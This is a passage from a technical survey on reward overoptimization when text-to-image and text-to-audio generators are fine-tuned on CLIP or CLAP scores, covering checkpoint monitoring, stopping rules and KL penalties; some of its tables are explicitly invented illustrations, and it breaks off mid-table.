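L_DPO is the DPO loss, adapted to flow models. L_FM is the ordinary training loss of a flow model, calculated on the winning clip. L_DPO depends only on the gap between the generator's errors on the two clips, so it can fall even when the generator gets worse at producing both. For example, if the error rises from 1.50 to 1.55 on winners and from 1.50 to 1.65 on losers, the gap widens and L_DPO falls. L_FM penalizes the larger error on the winners. With both losses, the errors still grew from round to round, but more slowly than with L_DPO alone, and the CLAP scores were higher.

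People rated different versions of the generator on 50 prompts from AudioCaps. The team put each rater's scores on a common scale with an average of zero. They also trained the original model for one round on each of two fixed sets of preference data from earlier projects, Audio-Alpaca and BATON. In BATON, people had labeled whether each clip matched its prompt.

| Version | CLAP score | KL metric (lower is better) | Rated quality | Rated match with the prompt |
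|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.431 | 1.22 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| One round with CLAP-ranked pairs | 0.453 | 1.18 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Final model | 0.480 | 1.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| One round with Audio-Alpaca | 0.448 | 1.20 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| One round with BATON | 0.437 | 1.20 | −0.21 | −0.04 |

The CLAP score, the KL metric and both human ratings improved together. By Elo score, the final model would beat the original in about 82 percent of comparisons of how well the audio matched the prompt. One round of training on CLAP-ranked pairs also led to better ratings than one round on BATON's human labels. This doesn't show that CLAP is a better judge than people, because only the CLAP-ranked pairs came from the generator itself.

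The team used one version of CLAP to rank the clips and another to evaluate the results, but the two are closely related, so the CLAP scores in the table are not fully independent of the training. The human ratings make up for this weakness.

The ratings suggest diminishing returns. In the first round, the rated match rose by 0.28 while the CLAP score rose by 0.022. In the later rounds combined, the rated match rose by only 0.11 while the CLAP score rose by another 0.027. The rated match therefore improved about a third as much per unit of CLAP score as in the first round. With 50 prompts, this could be partly chance, but it is what one would expect as a generator approaches the flat part of the curve. The team stopped after five rounds because the results had leveled off.

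These results also give some evidence about whether CLAP-ranked training makes the generator stack sounds on top of one another when the prompt describes a sequence. Raters had to judge whether the sounds appeared "in the described temporal order", so stacking should have lowered the rated match for those prompts. The rated match rose overall, which counts against a severe form of the problem at this level of optimization. A milder form could have gone undetected, because the rating combines order with other aspects of the match and many AudioCaps prompts name only one or two events.

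Generating new clips for every round was essential. When Hung and colleagues ran five rounds on one fixed set of pairs, the CLAP score fell after the second round and the KL metric worsened considerably. By the fifth round, both were worse than after the first. With new clips, the CLAP score rose until the fourth round and the KL metric kept improving.

The team suggests that overoptimization caused the decline on fixed data. They point out that each round measures drift from the latest version of the generator rather than from the original model, which weakens the restraint on drift. But the reward normally keeps rising during overoptimization, and here the CLAP score fell too. The generator seems more likely to have overfit to one set of pairs than to have exploited a weakness in CLAP.

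Selecting clips by CLAP score gave smaller benefits. Choosing the best of 15 clips from the final model raised the CLAP score from 0.480 to 0.502 and improved the KL metric from 1.15 to 1.11, but the Fréchet distance stayed about the same. *SCORE* (2025) likewise found that selection by CLAP raised the CLAP score by 10.8 percent but an automatic quality rating by only 1.4 percent.

### A CLAP reward for music

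In *DRAGON*, Bai, Casebeer and colleagues (2025) trained an instrumental music generator on 20 different rewards, including the CLAP score. They used a form of online preference optimization that generates two new pieces for every prompt before each training step. With CLAP as the reward, the average CLAP score on 2,185 test prompts rose from 0.300 to 0.317.

The trained generator also beat the original model in 68.7 percent of comparisons scored by a model that predicts how much people like a piece. The scoring model uses CLAP's audio network, so it may share CLAP's errors. The trained generator won 61 to 65 percent of comparisons on a Fréchet distance that does not use CLAP, which compares the features of a single piece with those of a collection of real music. This is more independent evidence that the audio improved, but it does not take the prompt into account.

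A generator trained on a broader reward won 65.4 percent of comparisons on CLAP score, while one trained on the CLAP score itself won 60.1 percent. The broader reward split each piece into short excerpts and compared their CLAP vectors with those of a collection of captions instead of with the piece's own prompt. In the TangoFlux experiments of Gu and colleagues, a broader reward also raised the CLAP score at least as much as rewarding that score directly.

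The listening test in *DRAGON* did not include the generator trained on the CLAP score. In the test, 21 people compared the original model with two others, one trained on the model of people's preferences and one on a Fréchet distance to real music. They preferred the trained versions in 60.2 and 61.0 percent of comparisons. The preference model had predicted 85.2 and 78.3 percent, although for full pieces and a wider range of prompts, whereas the listeners heard five-second excerpts. The preference model's prediction of 68.7 percent for the CLAP-trained generator may therefore also be too high. The listeners judged overall quality, so even a good result for that generator would not have shown whether its music matched the prompts.

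Bai and colleagues conclude that the CLAP score can stand in for human ratings when none are available, but that training on human ratings works better. In their collection of rated music, the CLAP score's correlation with human ratings was only 0.19. Most text-to-audio systems trained with a reward have nevertheless relied on CLAP, according to *Resonate* (2026), which uses an audio-language model as the judge instead.

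## Detecting overoptimization and stopping in time

When a generator overoptimizes a similarity reward, the score keeps rising while the outputs get worse, so the developer can't tell from the score when to stop. The developer has to save checkpoints (copies of the generator) during training and judge each one by other measures as well.

### What to record at each checkpoint

Before training, the developer holds out a set of prompts and sorts them by kind, such as single objects, object counts, spatial relations and written text. Every checkpoint then generates several outputs per prompt from the same set of starting noises, which removes one source of random variation.

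Checkpoints should be close together in score as well as in steps. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. With one of them, the reward jumped from 0.94 to 0.97 between consecutive checkpoints, and the best version of a generator could easily lie between two checkpoints that far apart.

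Five measures cover most of the known failures:

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized score | Training that stalls or suddenly jumps | Any exploit of the score |
| Held-out scorer of a different kind | Gains that exist only for the reward | Faults that both scorers ignore |
| Fréchet distance | Unnatural colors, textures or noise across the whole set | Outputs that don't fit their prompts |
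| Diversity | Near-identical outputs for the same prompt | Poor quality in varied outputs |
| Blind human comparison | Any fault that people notice | Small differences, unless people compare many pairs |

The held-out scorer could be a model that answers questions about the picture for a CLIP reward, or an audio-language model judge for a CLAP reward. *Resonate* trained a generator with GRPO on the CLAP score, which rose from 0.458 to 0.479, while an audio-language model judge's score rose from 0.651 to 0.711. That run did not train on the judge's score, so this is fairly good evidence that the audio actually matched the prompts better.

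In the main *Resonate* run, one version of the Qwen-Omni model supplied the reward and a newer version evaluated the result. The team used different versions to reduce the risk of reward hacking, but the two probably share some errors. A listening test provides stronger evidence. Ten experts rated the audio's relevance to the prompt at 3.37 out of 5 before training and 3.83 after.

Preference models raise a similar concern. Chae and colleagues trained generators with PickScore or an aesthetic score as the reward, and used ImageReward to check that the gains were not just reward hacking. PickScore and ImageReward come from different base models, but both learned from human preferences between images, so they may both favor the same superficial features. Chae and colleagues also plotted the reward on new prompts, which shows whether the gain carries over but doesn't rule out reward hacking,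 because an exploit can carry over too.

The Fréchet distance compares the features of the generated set with those of a reference set. For a single feature with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

(μ_generated − μ_reference)² + (σ_generated − σ_reference)².

The distance increases when the average output shifts or the outputs become less varied than the reference. The formula doesn't include the prompts, so shuffling the images among them would leave the distance unchanged.

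Passaro and colleagues measured the distance to the original model's own images, which shows how far the generator has drifted but also counts improvements as drift. The distance to real images can fall at first and then rise, so it can help developers choose a checkpoint. With small samples, even two batches from the same generator are some distance apart, so developers should calculate that distance first as a baseline.

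Diversity is the average of 1 − cosine similarity over all pairs of outputs for the same prompt, calculated from features that reflect how alike the outputs look or sound. Pooling outputs from different prompts would hide a loss of diversity, because a picture of a zebra always differs from a picture of a bus. In experiments by Passaro and colleagues, the original model had a diversity of 0.30 on one set of prompts, while the fine-tuned versions had between 0.10 and 0.22.

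Scores for single images can't detect a loss of variety among images generated from the same prompt. Liu and colleagues monitored training with four automatic measures of image quality and preference, calculated on diverse prompts. When they trained on PickScore without a KL penalty, image quality did not decline, but the images for each prompt became much less varied. Passaro and colleagues reported ImageReward and PickScore but did not use them to measure reward hacking, because neither can detect this loss of variety.

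In the human comparison, people see one output from the original model and one from the checkpoint, unlabeled and in random order. They say which fits the prompt better and, separately, which looks or sounds better. A result of 66 wins in 100 comparisons has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±9 percentage points. A test this small can reveal serious damage, but it cannot rank two checkpoints of similar quality.

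### Why a second CLIP or CLAP is a weak check

Many developers evaluate a CLIP-trained generator with another CLIP model. The two models usually learned from similar web images and captions with the same kind of loss, so they share many errors. For example, both may ignore word order and give higher scores to images that contain lettering.

Suppose that each model's score is the sum of the true quality, an error that both models share and an error of its own. All the parts are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 2 and 1. If the developer selects outputs by the first score, the second score rises by

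(1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 1) = 75 percent

as much as the first. The true quality rises by only 1/4, or 25 percent, as much. The second model seems to confirm most of the gain, although most of it is false.

In the GLIDE experiment of Nichol and colleagues, CLIP guidance also inflated the score from a separate CLIP model. Textures that exploit one model's quirks are less effective at raising another model's score, as Lee and Chang found with their 3D objects. A fall in a second model's score is therefore a useful warning, but a rise is poor evidence that the outputs have improved.

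PickScore and HPS are also weak checks on a CLIP reward, since both are fine-tuned CLIP models. Diversity measures can have the same problem. DreamSim, which Passaro and colleagues used, has one branch built on a CLIP model and another on DINO, a network trained only on images. Passaro and colleagues left out any result calculated with a network that was part of the reward or closely related to it. By that standard, a developer with a CLIP reward should use the DINO branch.

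*Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (2026) and *UT-AISTimprt submission for ICME 2026 Grand Challenge on Academic Text-to-Music Generation* (2026) both calculate the CLAP score and the Fréchet distance with the same CLAP model. The distance adds information because it would worsen if an exploit moved the audio vectors away from those of real music. But neither metric reflects anything that CLAP's audio network leaves out.

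### Five checkpoints and six stopping rules

The following numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern a developer should expect. The generator is trained on the CLIP score. The held-out score is the share of questions about the images that a second model answers correctly. The third column compares one image from the checkpoint with one from the original model for each of 100 prompts. The last column gives the share of 100 blind comparisons in which people preferred the checkpoint to the original model.

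| Checkpoint | CLIP score | Images that beat the original on CLIP score | Held-out scorer | Fréchet distance to real images | Diversity | Human wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.30 | – | 0.62 | 24.0 | 0.30 | – |
| 1 | 0.32 | 68 | 0.67 | 22.8 | 0.29 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.34 | 83 | 0.71 | 23.3 | 0.27 | 66% |
| 3 | 0.36 | 92 | 0.73 | 25.1 | 0.22 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 100 | 0.69 | 31.4 | 0.14 | 44% |
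| 5 | 0.44 | 100 | 0.58 | 46.0 | 0.07 | 25% |

Different rules lead to very different choices:

| Stopping rule | Checkpoint chosen |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps, ending at checkpoint 5 | 5 |
| Earliest checkpoint with the most images that beat the original on CLIP score | 4 |
| First checkpoint with a CLIP score of at least 0.35 | 3 |
| Highest held-out score | 3 |
| Most human wins | 2 |
| Lowest Fréchet distance | 1 |

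The held-out score peaks later than the human ratings because the scorer measures only the content of the picture. At checkpoint 3, the pictures contain more of the requested objects but have become more alike and less natural, so people rate them lower.

The human results for checkpoints 2 and 3 are too close to separate with 100 comparisons each. The developer can use the automatic measures to narrow the choice to these two and then have people compare them directly, which requires far fewer human comparisons than a large test of every checkpoint.

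In the table, the point where overoptimization begins depends on how it is defined. If it begins where the outputs stop improving, it begins after checkpoint 2. *GARDO* (2025) uses a stricter definition of reward hacking, which requires the optimized model to be worse than the original by the true standard. Under that definition, the problem begins only between checkpoints 3 and 4, so a developer who tests only whether the optimized model beats the original could miss the earlier decline.

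### Early stopping as a limit on optimization

Early stopping means ending training before the outputs get worse, or going back to a checkpoint from before they did. It works because each training step can move the generator only a limited distance from the original model, so fewer steps give the optimizer less opportunity to reach outputs that exploit the score.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d), gives an idea of how precise the stop has to be. Its peak is at the distance d* for which log d* = α/β − 1. At x times that distance, the gain as a share of the maximum is

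R(x d*) / R(d*) = x(1 − log x).

Stopping at half the best distance keeps 85 percent of the maximum gain. Going to twice the best distance keeps 61 percent, and at 2.72 times the best distance none of the gain remains. These figures come from language models, but if the curves for CLIP and CLAP rewards have a similar shape, stopping somewhat early loses little of the gain and is safer than stopping late.

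The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of steps. *Resonate*, for example, used 1,000 steps of GRPO. But the same number of steps can produce very different amounts of optimization. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that took about 700 steps to reach the same reward that Liu and colleagues' method reached in about 2,300. A step count from an earlier run is a reasonable guide only if the generator, reward, learning rate and training method stay the same. Hong and colleagues trained on HPS for about 3,000 steps but plotted only the first 1,200, because the measures began to collapse soon afterward.

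A threshold on the score adjusts for the speed of training. Passaro and colleagues evaluated the first checkpoint that reached a set reward, because reward hacking gets worse as training continues and a comparison at different rewards would be unfair. They counted a method as reaching the threshold only if it did so in all three runs with different random seeds. This is a good way to compare methods, but reaching the same reward does not mean doing the same damage:

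| Training on text rendering, at a reward of 0.96 | Fréchet distance to the original model | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker penalty on drift | 219 | 0.128 |
| Stronger penalty on drift | 138 | 0.185 |

The reward here measures whether the requested text appears correctly in the image, and both rows come from the same training method. With a threshold alone, the two generators would have counted as equally good.

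For a similarity score, the developer also needs a reason for the chosen threshold. One option is the average score of the best of 16 outputs from the original model. The original model can reach that level by selection, so training can match it without producing new kinds of output. The threshold is therefore cautious, but not guaranteed to be safe, because the selected outputs may already contain exploits.

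A developer can also set a minimum for diversity and stop when the generator falls below it. *iADD* (Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods in a related way, by the CLIP score each reached at a given level of diversity. As the score rose, two of the methods, including DDPO, produced increasingly cartoonish and oversaturated images, a problem that comparing only the final scores would have hidden.

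Stopping when a held-out scorer's rating peaks is better justified than any rule based on the reward, but random variation can create false peaks. In *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, two versions of a generator that differed only in random seed had CLAP scores of 0.285 and 0.300 on 100 prompts. One stage of training in the same experiment lowered the score from 0.290 to 0.283, a drop smaller than the gap between seeds and too small to justify stopping. The developer should train for a few more checkpoints and return to the best one only if the score stays below its peak. Hung and colleagues likewise stopped training TangoFlux once its results had leveled off.

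### Choosing a checkpoint by the reward itself

Kim and colleagues chose when to stop using a rule that needs no scoring model besides the reward. They trained for up to 1,000 steps with one method and up to 500 epochs with another. For each checkpoint, they counted the images that scored higher on the reward than the original model's images did, and they picked the earliest checkpoint at which this count reached its maximum.

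The rule has some advantages over taking the highest average score. An image with an extreme score counts as only one win, and once every image beats the original, further score increases don't affect the choice. In the invented table, the average CLIP score rises from 0.40 to 0.44 between checkpoints 4 and 5, but the number of wins stays at 100, so the rule chooses checkpoint 4.

However, people already preferred the original model to checkpoint 4. Suppose that vivid colors raise any picture's CLIP score by 0.05. As training spreads these colors to more images, each affected image becomes more likely to outscore the original model's. The number of wins is then highest when nearly all the images have this fault, so choosing a checkpoint by its wins repeats the error that occurred in training.

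Kim and colleagues argue that a reward that agrees better with people improves both training and checkpoint selection. They compared ordinary rewards with a corrected one that agreed better with human labels on their TIA2 benchmark. Reinforcement learning with the corrected reward greatly improved how well images matched the prompt, but image quality suffered. They suspect this happened because the people who labeled the benchmark mainly judged the match. Quality then had little influence on either training or checkpoint selection, so even a better reward needs a separate check on whatever it leaves out.

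### Choosing a checkpoint by image fidelity

Jia, Nan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward*, used the Fréchet distance to choose checkpoints. Their method, LaSRO, trains a second network to imitate the reward, then uses that network's gradient to fine-tune diffusion models that produce an image in two steps.

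The team plotted image fidelity, measured as the Fréchet distance to a curated set of reference images, against the reward every 1,000 training steps up to 5,000. They describe the curves as a trade-off between preserving fidelity and raising the reward. LaSRO balanced the two better than the three other methods they tested.

For each method, they then reported the checkpoint with the lowest Fréchet distance. They call this the elbow rule. At the selected checkpoints, LaSRO raised the reward from 0.781 to 0.998, while the other methods reached between 0.821 and 0.836. A developer who follows this rule gives up some reward that later checkpoints might have gained, but avoids checkpoints whose images have clearly moved away from the reference set.

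These experiments used the preference model ImageReward as the reward, not CLIP, so the curves give little information about how many steps a generator can safely train on a CLIP score. Fidelity may decline sooner with a CLIP reward, because ImageReward directly accounts for visual quality.

Jia and colleagues also point out that the Fréchet distance requires reference images and does not always agree with human judgment. They also looked at the images when they adjusted the learning rates. Because the distance ignores the prompt, the elbow rule could select a generator whose images look natural but don't show what the prompt asked for. The rule works best with a held-out scorer that checks whether images match their prompts.

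### The limits of early stopping

The best stopping point depends on the prompt. The original model may already draw "a dog" well, so further training on that prompt mostly changes the style. "A dog washing dishes" may need much more training before the dishes appear. Neupane and colleagues therefore report results separately for rare prompts, those on which the original model seldom gets a high reward.

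A single stopping point can be too late for some prompts and too early for others. Suppose that simple prompts peak at a distance of 1 and difficult ones at 3, and the developer stops at 2. By the formula from Gao and colleagues, the difficult prompts then have 94 percent of their maximum gain, but the simple ones have only 61 percent. An average over all prompts would hide this loss, so the developer should plot each kind of prompt separately.

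Repeated checking also makes the held-out scorer less reliable. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and each held-out score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, about 0.037 above the true value. Errors at neighboring checkpoints are usually similar, which reduces the effect, but a developer who also compares many learning rates and rewards has many more chances to select a lucky result.

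A developer who keeps choosing whatever raises the held-out score will favor outputs that exploit that scorer, as well as ones that score well through random error. The scorer then becomes another reward, even though it supplied no gradient. The developer should therefore reserve some prompts, and either another scorer or a human comparison, for a single test at the end. Gu and colleagues trained on the CLAP score, the Fréchet distance and the KL metric together, so none of the three could serve as an independent check on the result.

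Stopping also keeps any exploits the generator has already learned. An exploit that the original model often produces can spread within the first few rounds of training, while real improvements elsewhere are still raising the held-out score. The best checkpoint may then contain both the exploit and the improvements. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that early stopping ends training before the images collapse but does not address the causes of reward hacking. Even at the chosen checkpoint, the developer should look closely at the outputs with the largest gains in score and run the redaction test if any of them contain lettering.

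Early stopping also gives up any real improvement that would have come later. Liu and colleagues found that training with a well-tuned KL penalty reached the same high reward as training without one and preserved image quality, though it took longer. They conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping.

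## Penalizing distance from the original model

Early stopping limits drift from the original model by ending training. A KL penalty lets training continue but lowers the reward as the generator moves away from the original model, so further drift is favored only if it raises the score by more than it raises the penalty.

### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt c, let p(x | c) be the probability that the generator produces the output x, and let s(x, c) be its score. Training maximizes

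J(p) = E_p[s(x, c)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref),

where p_ref is the original model and the KL divergence is the average of log(p/p_ref) over the generator's own outputs. The setting β is the price of drift. At β = 0.05, moving one nat away from the original model pays off only if it raises the average score by more than 0.05.

To find the best possible generator, define

q(x | c) = p_ref(x | c) · exp(s(x, c)/β) / Z,

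where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives s = β(log q − log p_ref + log Z). Substituting this into the objective cancels the p_ref terms and leaves

J(p) = β log Z − β · KL(p ‖ q).

The first term doesn't depend on the generator, and the divergence in the second is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore q, which is the original probability multiplied by exp(score/β) and renormalized. DPO derives its loss from this solution, while reinforcement learning approaches it by trial and error.

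*GARDO* writes out what this means for any two outputs:

q(x₁)/q(x₂) = p_ref(x₁)/p_ref(x₂) · exp((s₁ − s₂)/β).

Two outputs with equal scores keep the same relative frequency as in the original model. A defect that doesn't affect the score should therefore stay about as rare as before. An exploit that raises the score becomes more common, by a factor that grows exponentially with the increase in score.

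### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. For one prompt, the original model produces a faithful picture 30 percent of the time, with a CLIP score of 0.32. It produces a picture with a missing object 69.9 percent of the time, with a score of 0.22. In the remaining 0.1 percent of cases it produces a picture that exploits the score and gets 0.45. The optimum for several values of β is:

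| β | Faithful | Missing an object | Exploiting | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.250 |
| 0.1 | 53.5% | 45.9% | 0.7% | 0.275 |
| 0.05 | 73.5% | 23.2% | 3.3% | 0.301 |
| 0.04 | 78.3% | 15.0% | 6.7% | 0.314 |
| 0.02 | 30.9% | 0.5% | 68.6% | 0.409 |

As the penalty weight β falls, the average score keeps rising, but the share of faithful pictures peaks at about 79 percent and then falls sharply. The original model produces 300 faithful pictures for every exploit. At β = 0.05, the exploit's score advantage of 0.13 multiplies its relative frequency by exp(2.6), or about 13, so faithful pictures still far outnumber exploits. At β = 0.02, the factor is exp(6.5), or about 665, which is enough for exploits to outnumber faithful pictures.

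The exploit overtakes the faithful picture when β falls below

(s_exploit − s_faithful) / log(p_faithful/p_exploit) = 0.13 / log 300 = 0.023.

The penalty thus protects against exploits only when they are rare enough for the chosen β. If the original model produced the exploit ten times as often, the limit would rise to 0.038. If the exploit were a thousand times rarer, the limit would fall only to 0.010, because it depends on the logarithm of the exploit's probability.

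This suggests that the penalty works better against bizarre exploits than against plausible ones. If an adversarial texture scores 0.20 more than a faithful picture but has a one-in-a-billion probability under the original model, and faithful pictures are still at 30 percent, any β above 0.010 keeps the texture less common than faithful pictures. Lettering might add only 0.08, but if the original model already writes words in 5 percent of its pictures, β has to stay above 0.045 to keep lettering less common. Stacked sounds are probably similar to lettering, since an ordinary audio generator often plays two events at once.

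The table shows where training would end if it ran to convergence. A short run may stop well before that, so a β that looks too small in this calculation can still be safe with early stopping.

### Computing the penalty step by step

For a diffusion model, nobody can calculate the divergence between final images directly. The same image can arise from countless sequences of noisy images, and its probability is a sum over all of them. Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, solved this by penalizing each denoising step. They prove that

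KL(p_θ(x₀ | c) ‖ p_ref(x₀ | c)) ≤ Σ_t E[KL(p_θ(x_(t−1) | x_t, c) ‖ p_ref(x_(t−1) | x_t, c))].

The proof has two parts. First, two generators are at least as easy to tell apart from the whole sequence of noisy images as from the final image alone, so the divergence between final images is at most the divergence between sequences. Second, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its starting noise times the probabilities of its steps. Both generators start from the same noise distribution, so that factor cancels in the ratio of their probabilities, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum over steps.

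Because the sum is an upper bound, it also penalizes changes to the intermediate steps that leave the final images unchanged. A change in the weights affects both the penalty at each step and the noisy images that later steps start from. Fan and colleagues ignored the second effect because it takes a lot of computation and training worked well without it. *DLPO* (2024) applied the stepwise penalty to a text-to-speech diffusion model and also tried subtracting the penalty from the reward.

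Each step is a normal distribution, and the two generators use the same variance, so the divergence depends only on the distance between their means. For flow models, Liu and colleagues derive

KL = (Δt/2) · (σ_t(1 − t)/(2t) + 1/σ_t)² · ‖v_θ − v_ref‖²,

where v_θ and v_ref are the velocities that the two models predict, Δt is the length of the step and σ_t is the strength of the added noise. The trainer runs both models on the same noisy image and compares their predictions. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) still states the training objective in this form, as the final reward minus β times the sum of the stepwise divergences.

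Liu and colleagues set σ_t = a√(t/(1 − t)), where a is a constant and time t runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image. This makes the factor in front of the velocity difference proportional to (1 − t)/t, so the same change in velocity is penalized 81 times as heavily at t = 0.1, when the image is nearly finished, as at t = 0.9. Since fine detail emerges late, the formula implies that the penalty should restrain added texture more than changes in composition. That would suit a similarity reward, but the team did not test whether it happens.

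### Training with and without the penalty

Fan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the single prompt "A green colored rabbit", with and without the penalty, using ImageReward as the reward. They had also considered CLIP, but on complex prompts it matched people's choices in only 55 percent of comparisons, compared with 65 percent for ImageReward.

Fan and colleagues averaged scores over 50 images from each model. With the penalty, the generator reached a high reward and a high aesthetic score. Without it, some images had oversaturated colors and unnatural shapes. The penalty helped less in supervised fine-tuning, where the model trains on a fixed set of images that the original model generated. It improved the aesthetic score but generally lowered the reward. They attribute the difference to which images the penalty covers. In reinforcement learning it covers the new images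 that the generator produces, including any with new faults, whereas in supervised fine-tuning it covers only the fixed set.

One prompt is weak evidence. The team also trained on 104 prompts at once, which raised the reward from 0.22 to 0.55, and on 183 at once, which raised it from 0.13 to 0.58. The aesthetic score stayed about the same in both runs. Both used the penalty, so they show that the reward can improve with the penalty in place, but not what would have happened without it.

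Liu and colleagues made a much stronger comparison. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each of their three rewards, with and without the penalty. Their checks for damage included ImageReward and DeQA, a model that rates distortions and artifacts.

| Reward in training | β | Result on that reward | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Object checks (GenEval) | 0 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
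| Object checks (GenEval) | 0.04 | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Correct written text | 0 | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Correct written text | 0.04 | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | 0 | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | 0.01 | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

The original model scored 0.63, 0.59 and 21.72 on the three rewards, so training with the penalty kept nearly all of the gain. For the first two rewards, the penalty also prevented most or all of the damage. For PickScore, the benefit was in variety and hardly shows in these measures. Liu and colleagues suspect that PickScore overlaps with the measures they used to look for damage.

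*dFlowGRPO* (2026) repeated the test on a different kind of generator, a discrete flow model. Training reached 0.93 on GenEval after 3,300 steps both without the penalty (β = 0) and with it (β = 0.01), and the penalty improved most of the other scores.

The clearest successes involve rewards that check for objects or letters and ignore almost everything else about the picture. The formula for two outputs predicts that the penalty works best here, because image quality barely affects the score and so depends on what the original model tends to produce. A similarity score also misses some aspects of the output, but it has features that an optimizer can exploit, and the penalty then has to outweigh the higher score gained by exploiting them. PickScore, a fine-tuned CLIP model, is the closest of these rewards to a similarity score, and its measured benefit to quality from the penalty was the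 smallest. Even with the penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional reward hacking on certain prompts.

### Choosing β for a similarity score

Published values of β are hard to transfer, because the same number means different things in different methods:

| Work | Reward | β |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | ImageReward, multiplied by 10 | 0.01 for one prompt, 0.001 for many |
| Liu and colleagues | Object checks, written text | 0.04 |
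| Liu and colleagues | PickScore | 0.01 |
| *dFlowGRPO* | Object checks | 0.01 |
| *Resonate* | Audio-language model judge | 0.04 |
| Kim and colleagues | Several, including CLIP | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25 (supervised fine-tuning) |

Multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 10, so Fan and colleagues' setting of 0.01 amounts to 0.001 per unit of ImageReward. GRPO rescales the reward less obviously, by dividing score differences by the group's standard deviation. If the CLIP scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.05, a β of 0.04 in GRPO corresponds very roughly to 0.002 in the worked example, far below the level at which the exploit took over. The penalty also has less effect as the scores in a group become more alike.

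The sweep by Kim and colleagues belongs to yet another method. For each prompt, they generated 100 images with the original model, kept the ten with the highest reward r and trained on those to maximize the average of

r · log p_θ + β · log(p_θ/p_ref).

Since p_ref is fixed, this is the same as giving each image the weight r + β. For two images with CLIP scores of 0.36 and 0.30, the first counts 20 percent more than the second at β = 0 but only 5 percent more at β = 1. A large β therefore gives all the selected images nearly the same weight, regardless of score. They tried five values of β and used the one that gave the most improvement.

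Only two of these works used plain similarity scores as rewards. Kim and colleagues trained on scores from CLIP and BLIP-2, another image-text model, and *Resonate*, an audio paper, ran one comparison with CLAP. *Resonate* used a single value of β, so its results don't show how much the penalty contributed. Kim and colleagues' examples of overoptimized CLIP images don't show that the penalty failed, because the range of β they searched includes zero and the images may have come from a run without a penalty.

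A developer with a CLIP or CLAP reward therefore has to find β by experiment. One way is to train with several values, each ten times the last, and use a held-out scorer and a measure of diversity to compare the generators when they have reached the same average reward. Comparing them after the same number of steps would favor the largest β, since that generator has moved the least from the original model.

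### Slower training and an outdated anchor

The penalty also slows real improvement. *GARDO* trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval for 2,000 steps and reached 0.95 without a penalty but only 0.81 with β = 0.01. Liu and colleagues did reach 0.95 with the penalty, but they needed longer training. The *GARDO* runs with β = 0.01 also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which changes the effective strength of the penalty.

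The penalty delayed training more with DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement learning method. Without a penalty, training reached 0.94 in 400 steps. With β = 0.04, it reached 0.72 in 400 steps and 0.90 in 1,200. Over those extra 800 steps, ImageReward fell from 1.14 to 0.89 and the aesthetic score from 4.87 to 4.55, so the penalty slowed the damage but did not prevent it.

A deeper objection is that the penalty discourages everything the original model rarely produced, including correct answers to difficult prompts. Suppose the original model draws ten apples correctly in 1 percent of its attempts, and a correct picture scores 0.10 more than an incorrect one. At β = 0.05, the optimal model would still draw them correctly in only about 7 percent of attempts. Lowering β would raise that percentage, but it would also make rare exploits more frequent in the same way.

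A counting experiment in *GARDO* shows that the penalty can limit what a model learns. The experiment trained models for 2,000 steps on prompts with one to nine objects. Accuracy on these prompts rose from 28 percent to 41 percent with β = 0.04, to 56 percent with β = 0.01 and to 77 percent without a penalty. On prompts for ten objects, accuracy rose from 1 percent to 9, 27 and 28 percent, respectively. The stronger penalty therefore limited improvement on ten-object prompts, which the original model almost always got wrong, while the weaker one had little effect on them.

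The original model can be a useful anchor even where its usual output is wrong. For the prompt "Four roses", Stable Diffusion tended to produce pictures related to the whiskey brand. After Fan and colleagues fine-tuned it on this prompt, it drew the flowers, and the reward rose from −0.52 to 1.12. Fine-tuning can overcome the original model's tendency if the right picture earns a sufficiently higher reward and the generator sometimes produces it during training.

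### Penalizing only suspicious outputs

*GARDO* tries to avoid the cost by applying the penalty selectively. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image outscores on the reward, and compares this with the average share it outscores on two other models, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward:

U = share outscored on the reward − average share outscored on the other models.

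An image that outscores 95 percent of the batch on the reward but only 30 and 40 percent on the other two has U = 0.95 − 0.35 = 0.60. At first, training applies the penalty only to the 10 percent of images with the highest U. The program raises that share by a tenth when the average U rises above its recent range and lowers it by a tenth when the average falls below that range.

The second change replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator whenever the divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 training steps at most. A third change rewards diversity by multiplying the advantage of each above-average image by its distance from the most similar image in its group. The team also dropped the division by the standard deviation.

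On GenEval, after 2,000 steps, the results were:

| Version | GenEval | CLIP score × 100 | HPSv3 | Diversity |
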